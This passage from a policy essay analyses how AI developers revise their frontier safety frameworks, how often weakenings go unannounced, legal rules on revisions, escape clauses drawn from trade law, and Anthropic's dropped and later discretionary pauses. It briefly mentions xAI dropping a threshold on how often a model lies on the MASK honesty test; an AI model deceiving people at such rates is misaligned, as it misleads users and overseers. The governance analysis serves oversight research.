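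| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |

Lists did slightly better than prose overall, with a lower strict rate (61 per cent against 70), but with only eight revisions the difference could easily be chance. Length did not help much either. Google DeepMind's account of its version 3.1 has the lowest strict rate in the table at 358 words, while Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to about 14,000 words.

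In its announcement, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It said that Risk Reports would appear every three to six months, but not that a fourfold increase in effective compute would no longer trigger a full assessment. It also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without telling readers where to find them.

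### What a redline adds

A redline is a copy of a revised document that marks every change from the previous text. Anthropic has published redlines for five of the eight revisions to its scaling policy, but not for the rewrite that produced *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The policy's changelog has only two sentences on that rewrite, and one of them refers readers to a blog post.

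Zhu traced one redlined revision in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1. It had 61 commitments and five material changes, all marked in the redline. A reader with only the two prose accounts would have missed two of these changes on the strict measure and one on the lenient measure.

A redline gets a perfect score by definition because it shows every edit, but it has limits as a guide. Six of the 15 passages it marked here were editorial, and nothing Anthropic published gave the direction of two of the five material changes. For a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, a redline would mark nearly everything, and readers would have to work out which new paragraph replaced which old one.

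Even a redline helps only if the developer says there is a new version. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta's replacement for version 1.1 no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable existing ones.

### Which way the changes went

Zhu found 306 material changes across all twelve revisions, not counting new commitments. In 230 of them (75 per cent), the developer weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

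The 75 per cent figure is the share of changes that weakened a commitment, not a measure of how much weaker the frameworks became overall. It excludes the 173 commitments that developers added, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If additions count as strengthening, the figure falls to 48 per cent. Zhu's rules also count a change as weakening if it strengthens a commitment in some ways and weakens it in others. Leaving out these mixed changes lowers the original figure to 70 per cent.

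Developers were less clear about changes that weakened a commitment than about changes that strengthened one. On the strict measure, they failed to identify 70 per cent of the weakening changes and 52 per cent of the strengthening ones. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers therefore mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make clear whether the commitment had become weaker or stronger.

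The strict gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions with an account of the changes, which is some evidence that it isn't due to one developer alone. But several revisions contained only two or four changes that strengthened the framework, and the statistical test treats changes in the same revision as independent even though the same people probably wrote about all of them.

### Who did the coding

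The most serious limitation is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disputed cases. Claude models assisted with the first pass and did all the reliability checks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote two of the eight accounts. The results show no sign that the models favoured Anthropic, but human coders would be better placed to rule this out.

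Two further Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They nearly always agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material. Agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers conventionally require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The totals differed less than the individual codes did, with a strict rate on that sample of 58 per cent using Zhu's codes and 52 and 55 per cent using the other two sets.

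The lenient rate is less stable than the strict rate. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, many moved from silent to partly announced, and the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, so "about two-thirds" is a safer figure to quote than "30 per cent".

Careful readers can also disagree about whether a change weakens a framework. Zhu counts Anthropic's promise to pause as silently weakened in version 2.0, because the company could now use interim safeguards instead. But version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training in some circumstances, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* treats the main elements of the first policy as continuing until 3.0. Zhu also didn't compare AI companies with other industries, so the analysis doesn't show whether banks or airlines announce changes to their safety policies more fully than AI companies do.

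### Google DeepMind and xAI

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues concluded that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification.

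In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling ("2x") from its threshold for accelerated research, but described the definitions as "sharpened" in its announcement. Zhu gives more examples, some from Stelling and colleagues. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety cases (the arguments that a model is safe enough) through adversarial testing, but its new text allowed updates "if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to ask who approved a decision.

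In August 2025 xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In June 2026 it dropped a requirement that a model be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The new text instead refers to acceptance criteria for each risk. The old limit was lax, since a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would have passed, but anyone could have checked whether a model met it.

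The share of changes that weaken a framework is a poor basis for ranking developers. In Zhu's data, 65 per cent of xAI's traced changes were weakenings, compared with 88 per cent in the two Anthropic revisions counted in the totals. Anthropic started with more demanding commitments, so it had more to loosen, and the 88 per cent excludes its later redlined revisions, some of which added duties. xAI stands out because readers had to find its changes for themselves.

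### What the law requires

Two American states and the EU now regulate revisions:

| | Review | What must accompany a change | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | At least yearly | A public justification, if the change is material | 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | At least yearly | The same | 30 days |
| EU Code of Practice | At least every 12 months | A changelog explaining how and why the framework changed | Five business days, to the EU's AI Office |

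California's rules took effect in January 2026. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a framework must also state the criteria that trigger an update. The law does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so a developer has some discretion to decide that a change needs no justification.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended act has the same yearly review and 30-day justification requirements as California's law. Both laws apply these requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

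Both laws also require developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. A developer can therefore reduce its legal duty by weakening its framework, as long as the new text still covers the topics the law lists. The 30 days run from the modification, so the public may not see the justification until a month after the change. Anthropic's own rule is stricter on timing because it requires publication by the effective date.

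That stricter rule applies to the RSP, but Anthropic handles legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It rewrote the research threshold in that framework on 24 July 2026, 16 days after rewriting it in the RSP. Zhu could not obtain the framework's three earlier versions, so outsiders may be unable to check its changelog against them.

There is no sign yet that the Californian duty has made changes easier to find. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions with an account before January 2026 and 67 per cent for the five since then, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect. Zhu found no account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which also falls in the later period, though the search may have missed a justification.

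### Should developers have to list every change?

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and say whether it makes the framework stricter or looser. Even an honest justification can leave readers unable to find the changes. For example, a developer could write "We made our requirements less prescriptive" without identifying which of 40 requirements changed.

Zhu adds that a redline would satisfy this duty automatically, but the study's own test suggests otherwise, because the redline did not show the direction of two changes. A developer would have to write the directions down and might describe them too favorably. A simple rule would limit this. A change weakens the commitment, whatever the reason for it, if it allows conduct that would have broken the old text. It strengthens the commitment if it prohibits conduct that the old text allowed, and some changes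 do both.

Version 3.4 of the RSP is a good trial, because its changelog already has five numbered entries:

- Sharing an unredacted report with 200 employees would have broken the old rule if more had regular clearance. This is a weakening, and the entry makes that clear.
- A company that hid the existence of a redaction would now break the rule, so this is a strengthening. Anthropic noted that its previous report already met the new standard.
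- A report may now describe the position up to 30 days before publication. This lets Anthropic omit recent developments, so it is a weakening, although Anthropic expects it to make the reports more thorough.
- Several outside reviewers may now split a report between them. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Whether it weakens the rule depends on whether the old text required one reviewer to read everything.
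- The research threshold no longer counts AI tools that merely keep progress at its old pace. Anthropic presents this as a better statement of its purpose. It is also a weakening if the old text counted them, which was itself in dispute.

The test settles three of the five and shows what is unclear about the other two. It works badly on vague commitments because nobody can say what would count as breaking them.

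The effort of compiling a list of changes is a weaker objection than it used to be. A list for version 3.0 would have had 86 entries, but a language model can draft one, and Zhu's repeated runs agreed closely on which changes were material. Outsiders could produce such lists too, but one from the developer is still worth having because it commits the company to an interpretation that critics can check.

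A better objection is that the duty to announce weakenings might encourage vagueness. A developer that promised to act when research speeds up twofold would have to announce raising that threshold to threefold. It could avoid any such announcement by promising only to act on "substantial" acceleration. Regulators would therefore need to look at how specific a framework is as well as how openly the developer changes it.

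### When revision is learning

Developers reply that frequent revision shows a framework is working. Anthropic presented version 3.0 as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and parts of the record support this. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval because earlier tests had been rushed, and it took less than six weeks to fix the ambiguity that readers found in version 3.0.

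In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the change from version 2.2 to 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A company may learn that it should not have made a promise, but the people who relied on it still lose something when it is broken. Under a commercial contract, they would have to agree to the change or could claim compensation. Members of the public who relied on a framework generally have neither protection, so a developer should at least give them advance notice.

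Developers that loosen more commitments than they tighten may still only be learning, since they wrote the commitments before trying them and may have been too strict at first. A developer gives better evidence of learning when it explains what it learned and replaces the old rule. Anthropic did this when it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far from the threshold, but Google DeepMind did not when it deleted "2x" and described the result as sharper.

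Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* already uses a better format, keeping the original text of each goal the company has completed or meaningfully changed. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards more effectively than its bug bounty participants. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company reported completing the goal on 6 October. Anthropic also says it will strive not to make a roadmap goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it, but the RSP has no such rule for its own commitments.

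A rule that makes commitments harder to weaken has two drawbacks. A developer that expects to need the trust's consent to loosen a commitment may promise less to begin with, and a mistaken commitment will stay in force longer. A short delay and a narrow definition of weakening keep both drawbacks small. Real emergencies need an escape clause, separate from the process for permanently changing the text.

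### A sample update clause

1. The chief executive, the safety officer or the Trust may propose a change to this framework. The board must approve it. If it weakens a commitment, the Trust must also consent in writing.
2. A change weakens a commitment if conduct that would have broken the old text complies with the new one, even if the change also strengthens the commitment in another respect. If the board and the Trust disagree about this, the change counts as weakening.
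3. The Developer will publish a weakening change at least 30 days before it takes effect and will respond to the main comments it receives. Other changes may take effect on publication.
4. With every new version, the Developer will publish a redline and a list of all changed commitments. Each entry will give the old and new text, the direction and the reason. If a commitment has moved to another document, the entry will link to it.
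5. If a model is already in testing when a weakening change takes effect, the old text continues to govern that model until the Developer has published an assessment of it under both texts.
6. An official interpretation that decides whether a duty applies counts as a change.
7. Every edit to the published file creates a new version number, and all earlier versions will stay online.

Under this clause, Anthropic could have adopted version 3.2 on the day it was ready, because that version only gave the trust more power. At least two changes in version 3.4 would have needed the trust's consent and 30 days' notice. One circulated unredacted reports to fewer people, and the other let a report describe the position as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The company could still have immediately adopted the new duty to disclose redactions by publishing it as a separate version.

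Paragraph 6 is included because a developer can interpret a framework more loosely without changing its wording. Someone has to make judgement calls on interpretation, and the RSP allows the Responsible Scaling Officer to do so. But the developer decides which interpretations are official, and employees may follow an unwritten one for months before outsiders learn of it. Paragraph 1 has a similar weakness, because it works only if the trust is willing to refuse. If the company can replace the trustees or limit what they see, their consent will add little to the board's.

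## Escape clauses and promises that depend on competitors

An escape clause lets a party depart from a commitment in stated circumstances. In safety frameworks, these clauses mostly concern competitors, because a developer that stops work on a dangerous model may simply lose its lead to a less careful company. But some competitor is nearly always close behind and less careful in some respect, so a loosely worded exception for competition could excuse almost any departure.

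### What trade agreements show about exits

Governments face a similar problem with tariffs. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a country that has promised low tariffs raise them temporarily if a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. The government must first hold a public investigation and notify the other members. It must also try to agree on compensation with the exporting countries, which can sometimes retaliate if they can't reach a deal. The extra protection can last up to four years, or eight with an extension, and the government must then wait before protecting the same product again.

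Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger explained in *A Theory of Managed Trade* (1990) how an escape clause can strengthen an agreement. Nobody can force a government to keep its tariffs low, so it keeps them low only while the future benefits of cooperation outweigh what it could gain by cheating today. That gain is largest when imports surge, so an agreement might collapse in the first surge unless it lets governments raise tariffs temporarily.

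A voluntary safety framework also lasts only as long as the developer prefers to keep it. Suppose a safeguard normally costs a developer $10 million a quarter, but in one quarter out of ten a rival's release raises the cost to $100 million, mostly in lost sales. Breaking the promise would cost the developer $60 million in lost trust. It will therefore keep a rigid promise in ordinary quarters and break it the first time the rival surges. Now suppose that the developer can instead suspend the safeguard for one quarter at a price:

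- Below $10 million, it will use the exit every quarter, and the promise is worthless.
- Between $10 million and $60 million, it will use the exit only when the rival surges, then restore the safeguard.
- Above $60 million, it will break the promise instead, because that is cheaper.

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner reached the same conclusion about trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Using an exit should cost enough that governments don't do it constantly, but not so much that they abandon the agreement. Other countries also have to see that a government has used the exit and paid for it. In their model, the trade institution mainly confirms the payment rather than punishing governments.

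Outsiders often cannot tell how much pressure a party is under, so the party may exaggerate it. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies this problem. Limiting repeated use of the escape clause helps, because a government that uses it now cannot use it again for some time and so has a reason to save it for a real emergency.

In *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* (2010), Henrik Horn, Giovanni Maggi and Staiger assume that each extra contingency in an agreement adds to the cost of writing it. This cost also helps explain why governments combine simple tariff ceilings with a few escape clauses instead of agreeing on a tariff for every situation.

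An escape clause with demanding conditions works only if there is no easier way out. Governments have used the WTO's escape clause far less often than anti-dumping duties, which they can aim at exporters from particular countries without offering compensation. An AI developer can avoid the conditions of its framework's escape clause by rewriting the framework.

In a customer contract, the parties can set the price of an exit more exactly. If replacing the pinned model early would cost the hospital group $50,000 in extra checking, the contract can let the vendor do it if it pays the group $50,000. The vendor will then replace the model early only when keeping it would cost more than $50,000. A missing safeguard has no such agreed price, and nobody would collect the payment for the public.

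### METR's and OpenAI's clauses

METR, which helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, published a sample escape clause in 2023. The clause allowed a developer to keep scaling up its models if it believed that other companies' continued scaling posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

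To use the escape clause, a company had to tell a government that its product could cause a catastrophe, which invites the government to intervene. However, METR did not require the company to tell the public, and the company decided for itself whether the clause's conditions were met.

Anthropic's first RSP had a narrower exception. GovAI recounts that it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely imminent. The second version extended the exception to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would also invest significantly in arguing for US government action.

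OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area where a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

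This is a better trigger than METR's, because a released model is easier to check than a belief about the risk from an entire industry. But OpenAI judges whether each condition is met, and the provision sets no date for restoring the safeguards. The condition on overall risk is also weak against cumulative changes. If five developers relax their safeguards in turn, each may correctly say that its own change adds little, even though the total increase in risk is large.

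### Anthropic's three conditional promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of the company's own plans are unconditional. For example, it will keep classifiers against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as its first ones. Anthropic does not promise to follow the more demanding industry recommendations alone, but an appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors:

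1. Anthropic has built a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay until it can.
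3. Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic has no duty to delay when several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which may be the most common situation. It also has no duty to delay when it cannot tell how safe its competitors are, so a single secretive rival can prevent the second commitment from applying. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

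GovAI points out that the policy's starting point has changed. Under the old RSP, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker requirements and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change also matters when Anthropic cannot find out what a rival is doing. Under the old policy, its own safeguards stayed in force in that case.

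The new policy has a procedure for going ahead despite high risk. Anthropic may decide that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but justify continuing partly because its own models add little to that risk. It must then publish a comparison with competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to obtain regulation. If the comparison plays a "major role" in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. This gives the trust a veto, but only if somebody first decides that the comparison played a major role.

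| | METR's model clause, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, since February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Safeguards required | Safeguards required | Industry recommendations not binding |
| What changes the duty | Others' scaling is unacceptably risky and alternatives have failed | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or rivals are demonstrably safe |
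| Who judges | The developer | OpenAI | Anthropic, with board and trust approval in some cases |
| Evidence | The developer's belief | Rigorous confirmation | "Clear" or "strong" evidence |
| Disclosure | Admission to staff, board and authorities that scaling is unsafe | Public acknowledgement and support for the claim to be safer than the rival | Comparison with competitors in a Risk Report |
| If the evidence is unclear | Safeguards stay | Safeguards stay | No duty to delay |

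### Why Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause

Anthropic mainly argued that the risk to society depends on all developers together. It said that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

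Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 also described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. As with Claude Opus 4, quick tests of biological knowledge could neither establish nor rule out a serious risk. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company that paused on this evidence would struggle to persuade governments or competitors to join it. Anthropic also doubted that anyone could meet the highest safety levels alone, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

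Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, argued that the old policy had distorted the company's assessment of risk. Under that policy, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop developing models for a long time. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the threshold or that the safeguards would be ready. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

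Karnofsky also thought the policy had misdirected effort. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures against theft of model weights, such as limiting how much data could leave its network. He worried that this drew effort away from less glamorous improvements that would have protected the company from many kinds of attack. The next security level seemed so far out of reach that staff could only try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope for more time. By contrast, he credited the RSP with the company's progress in making its safeguards harder to get around, which was an ambitious but achievable goal.

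These observations come from someone with direct knowledge, who is also the person most responsible for the change. The point about distorted assessment is plausible, but Anthropic had other remedies besides removing the consequence. It could have let an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, or replaced an open-ended pause with a shorter one.

### The case against dropping it

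Critics answer that a promise matters only when keeping it requires a sacrifice. Anyone can promise to pause while no pause is necessary, but the promise protects nobody if the developer withdraws it when a sacrifice becomes likely. Mowshowitz objected that the revision broke promises people had relied on, one of which he describes as a promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

The old escape clause weakens this criticism because it shows that Anthropic had never promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. But it also strengthens the criticism, because the clause had conditions and Anthropic rewrote the policy without having to meet them, much as governments turn to anti-dumping duties to avoid the conditions of escape clauses in trade agreements. Karnofsky considered waiting and using the clause when the time came. He decided against it because he expected that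 nobody would be alarmed, and that other developers would learn they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. A critic could say that other developers learned the same lesson from the revision.

GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the third because the second would tempt the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They also welcomed the Risk Reports and the promise to match better safeguards at similar cost.

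GovAI still had substantial concerns. It thought Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting to high risk would alarm people less than a pause would. It also worried that competitors might weaken their own promises without adding any transparency, and thought that Anthropic, by its own logic, should have pushed harder for regulation. GovAI suggested further promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. GovAI was also unsure whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its unconditional commitments.

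A limited pause would be a fourth option. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), a reply to the writer Scott Alexander's case against unilateral pauses, defends a version in which one developer stops training frontier models, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if others do not follow. Irving thinks a promise to pause if others do isn't necessarily easier to obtain than a unilateral pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies seldom do.

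The same objection applies to Anthropic's appendix. The company has to judge what its competitors will soon build and how safe they are before it knows whether it has a duty. Under Irving's plan, it pauses first and then watches whether others stop. It is still hard to verify that they have, since a rival can claim to have paused while training in secret. But if the company is wrong, it loses a limited amount of time rather than its position in the industry.

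### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had held back some of its work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the measures as voluntary and unilateral. They included four separate delays:

| What Anthropic delayed | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| General release of new frontier models | Until it improves its misuse classifiers |
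| Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited use while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring |
| Pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if safety progress is unsatisfactory |
| Use of new frontier models to improve later ones | An experimental wait of 14 days after training |

Some news reports treated these measures as one. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the six-week delay to the public release, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) both make clear that it applied to pretraining. The pause on releases depended on the classifiers and had no fixed length. CyberScoop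 quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers were not yet at "the standard that we believe more capable models require".

No published commitment in the RSP appears to have required any of these steps. The first of the three conditional promises applies only with clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic had determined in November that it met its automated research threshold, but Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second promise applies only with strong evidence that all close competitors are safe, which he did not claim to have.

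The unconditional promise on classifiers is the nearest match, but it sets only a minimum. Amodei complained that the classifiers fell short of what more capable models needed, not that they had become weaker than the company's first ones. CyberScoop links the delay to fears of hacking, and GovAI notes that version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had removed references to cyber operations. Version 3.4 also says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments do not cover, which permits a pause but does not require one.

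The pause was therefore discretionary, but it is still useful evidence, because Anthropic delayed launches when nobody had forced it to. It had also done something similar before. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei cited the company's decision to hold back Mythos for four months. Supporters of version 3.0 can argue that a company without a rigid promise may still stop when it sees a reason to. Critics can reply that if Anthropic can pause, it could have promised to pause in stated circumstances.

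A discretionary pause is much less useful to outsiders than a promise. They cannot predict the next pause or tell whether this one ended too soon, because Amodei's stated condition sets no test score that the classifiers must reach. Amodei also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is worded as a commitment, but it depends on what the company itself believes.

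How much the delays would set a company back is also disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the companies are. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. Other research continues during the delay, so a company can lose weeks on one model without slowing much overall. On the same modelling, the 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

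Investors did not seem worried. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, although other news may have contributed. Besides delaying products, the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This reassignment resembles part of Irving's plan and may matter more than the six weeks.

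Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time. To turn the release pause into a promise, Anthropic would have to publish the standard for its classifiers, name who decides whether they meet it, and commit to holding back any model without classifiers that meet it.

### A sample escape clause

A developer that makes such a promise could attach this exit:

1. The Developer may suspend a safeguard only if a competitor has released a model above the same capability threshold with clearly weaker safeguards. Forecasts and rumours about competitors do not count.
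2. An outside evaluator must first confirm this in writing. The safeguard stays in force until then.
3. Before the suspension begins, the Developer will publish the evidence, name the safeguard, and estimate how much risk the suspension adds. It will also state whether it still considers its own models safe, whatever its competitors are doing.
4. The Developer's remaining safeguards must be stronger than the competitor's.
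5. The suspension ends after 90 days. The Developer may not suspend the same safeguard again for 180 days.
6. During the suspension, the Developer will pay half of its profit from the affected models into an independent fund for safety research.
7. The Developer may not change this framework to achieve the same result without meeting the same conditions.

Paragraph 3 keeps METR's admission but makes it public. It also calls for an estimate, because a developer in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity could honestly deny knowing that its models were unsafe. Paragraph 6 makes the exit less attractive to a company that wants it mainly for the money, but a company that wants to stay at the frontier for the sake of safety could still use it. The right share is a guess, and if it is too high, the developer will abandon the framework, as in the earlier example with a price above $60 million.

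Paragraph 1 will sometimes be too strict. A rival may gain a decisive lead with a model that it uses only internally, and the developer could not respond until the rival released it. But if suspicion counted as evidence, developers could lower their safeguards in response to rivals that don't exist. The evaluator in paragraph 2 may also be unable to inspect the competitor's safeguards, and then the developer has to keep its own. Developers will dislike that result, but it gives them a reason to support rules that require every company to let evaluators in.

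## Renegotiation rights in long-term and government agreements

An escape clause lets a party depart from a promise without the other side's consent. A renegotiation right only obliges the other side to talk when a stated event occurs, so its value depends on the default terms, which apply if the talks fail.

### Why default terms decide who gains

Neither side will accept a new deal that leaves it worse off than the default terms, so those terms set the least each side can end up with. Suppose the vendor withdraws the old version of its model and releases a new one worth $12 million a year to the hospital group, and the contract sets no price for the new version. If the group leaves, it can get $4 million a year of value from a rival product after switching costs, so the vendor can charge up to $8 million a year.

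Now suppose the contract lets the group keep the old version, worth $10 million, for $3 million. Keeping it would net the group $7 million, so the vendor can charge at most $5 million for the new version. The right saves the group up to $3 million a year, even if the group never exercises it.

The right also protects the vendor, which can now count on $3 million and won't accept less. Leaving aside the vendor's running costs, the range of possible prices shrinks from $0–8 million to $3–5 million. If the two sides always split their gains equally, the price is $4 million in both cases. The right therefore lowers the hospital group's price only if the vendor is the tougher bargainer, which is likely once the group depends on it. Whichever side bargains harder, the narrower range reduces the value that resentment would destroy, from $4 million to $1 million in Hart and Moore's model with θ at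 one half.

The default price matters as much as the right itself. If the old version cost $6 million, keeping it would be worth only $4 million to the hospital, no better than leaving, and the vendor could again charge $8 million. The protection also ends when the model's developer switches off the old version, so the hospital should finish bargaining before then.

### Defaults and investment

Economists became interested in default terms as a cure for hold-up. Suppose the hospital could spend $1.5 million a year training its staff, which would make either version worth $2 million more but would be useless with a rival product:

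| $ million a year | No right to keep the old version | Right to keep it for 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital's best alternative, before training | 4 | 7 |
| Highest price for the new version | 8 | 5 |
| Best alternative, after training | 4 | 9 |
| Highest price for the new version | 10 | 5 |
| Hospital's gain from training, before its cost | 0 | 2 |

Without the right, a vendor with all the bargaining power raises its price by the full $2 million, so the hospital doesn't train anyone. The right lets the hospital keep the $2 million, which covers the cost of the training.

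Three papers from the 1990s worked out how to write such defaults. Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey (1994) showed that the parties can protect both sides' investments if they control both the default terms and who has the bargaining power in the renegotiation. The side without bargaining power gets exactly its default, which the contract sets so that investing is worthwhile. The other side gets everything above that, so it also has good reason to invest. The contract can give one side the bargaining power by making delay expensive for the other, for example through a deposit that shrinks each day.

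Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt (1995) used a simpler device, an option that lets the seller decide whether to deliver and sets one price for delivery and another for non-delivery. A court only has to see whether the seller delivered. Aaron Edlin and Stefan Reichelstein (1996) showed that an ordinary contract for a fixed quantity at a fixed price, backed by ordinary legal remedies, can be enough when only one side invests.

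All three solutions depend on choosing the right default. If training added $2 million to the new version's value but only $1 million to the old one's, the hospital would keep only $1 million of the benefit and would not train its staff, although the training is worth its cost. If training added more value to the old version than to the new one, the hospital might spend too much on training to strengthen its bargaining position.

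Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch (1999) showed that when investments mainly benefit the other side and the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, a contract may do no better than having none. Physicians who send back corrected drafts are making this kind of investment, because the corrections mostly improve the vendor's next model and don't change what the hospital gets if renegotiation fails. The hospital should ask for something in return, such as a discount, when it hands over the corrections.

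### How often parties reopen contracts

Renegotiation can make both sides better off. Susarla (2012), in *Contractual Flexibility, Rent Seeking, and Renegotiation Design*, examined 141 IT outsourcing contracts and found that three terms were associated with amendments that benefited at least one party without harming the other: provisions for flexibility, a right to end the contract without giving a reason, and a right for the vendor to reuse what it had learned.

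The second is surprising, since a customer could use the threat of leaving to demand concessions from the vendor. But a customer that can leave has less to fear from reopening the terms, and the vendor has a reason to propose improvements. The third presumably helps because the vendor can profit elsewhere from solving one customer's problem. Susarla allowed for the possibility that parties chose these terms because they already expected good amendments. Bhattacharya explains in *Susarla et al 2012* that the contracts came largely from companies' filings with the US securities regulator, so small customers are probably rare among them. Informal pressure could also account for part of the result.

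AI is giving customers a new reason to reopen contracts. HFS Research's *AI drives IT contract renegotiations within 24 months as pricing models shift* reports that buyers of IT services used to renegotiate just before renewal but now do so midway through the contract. Most large contracts signed in 2024 and early 2025 set prices before AI agents made the work cheaper.

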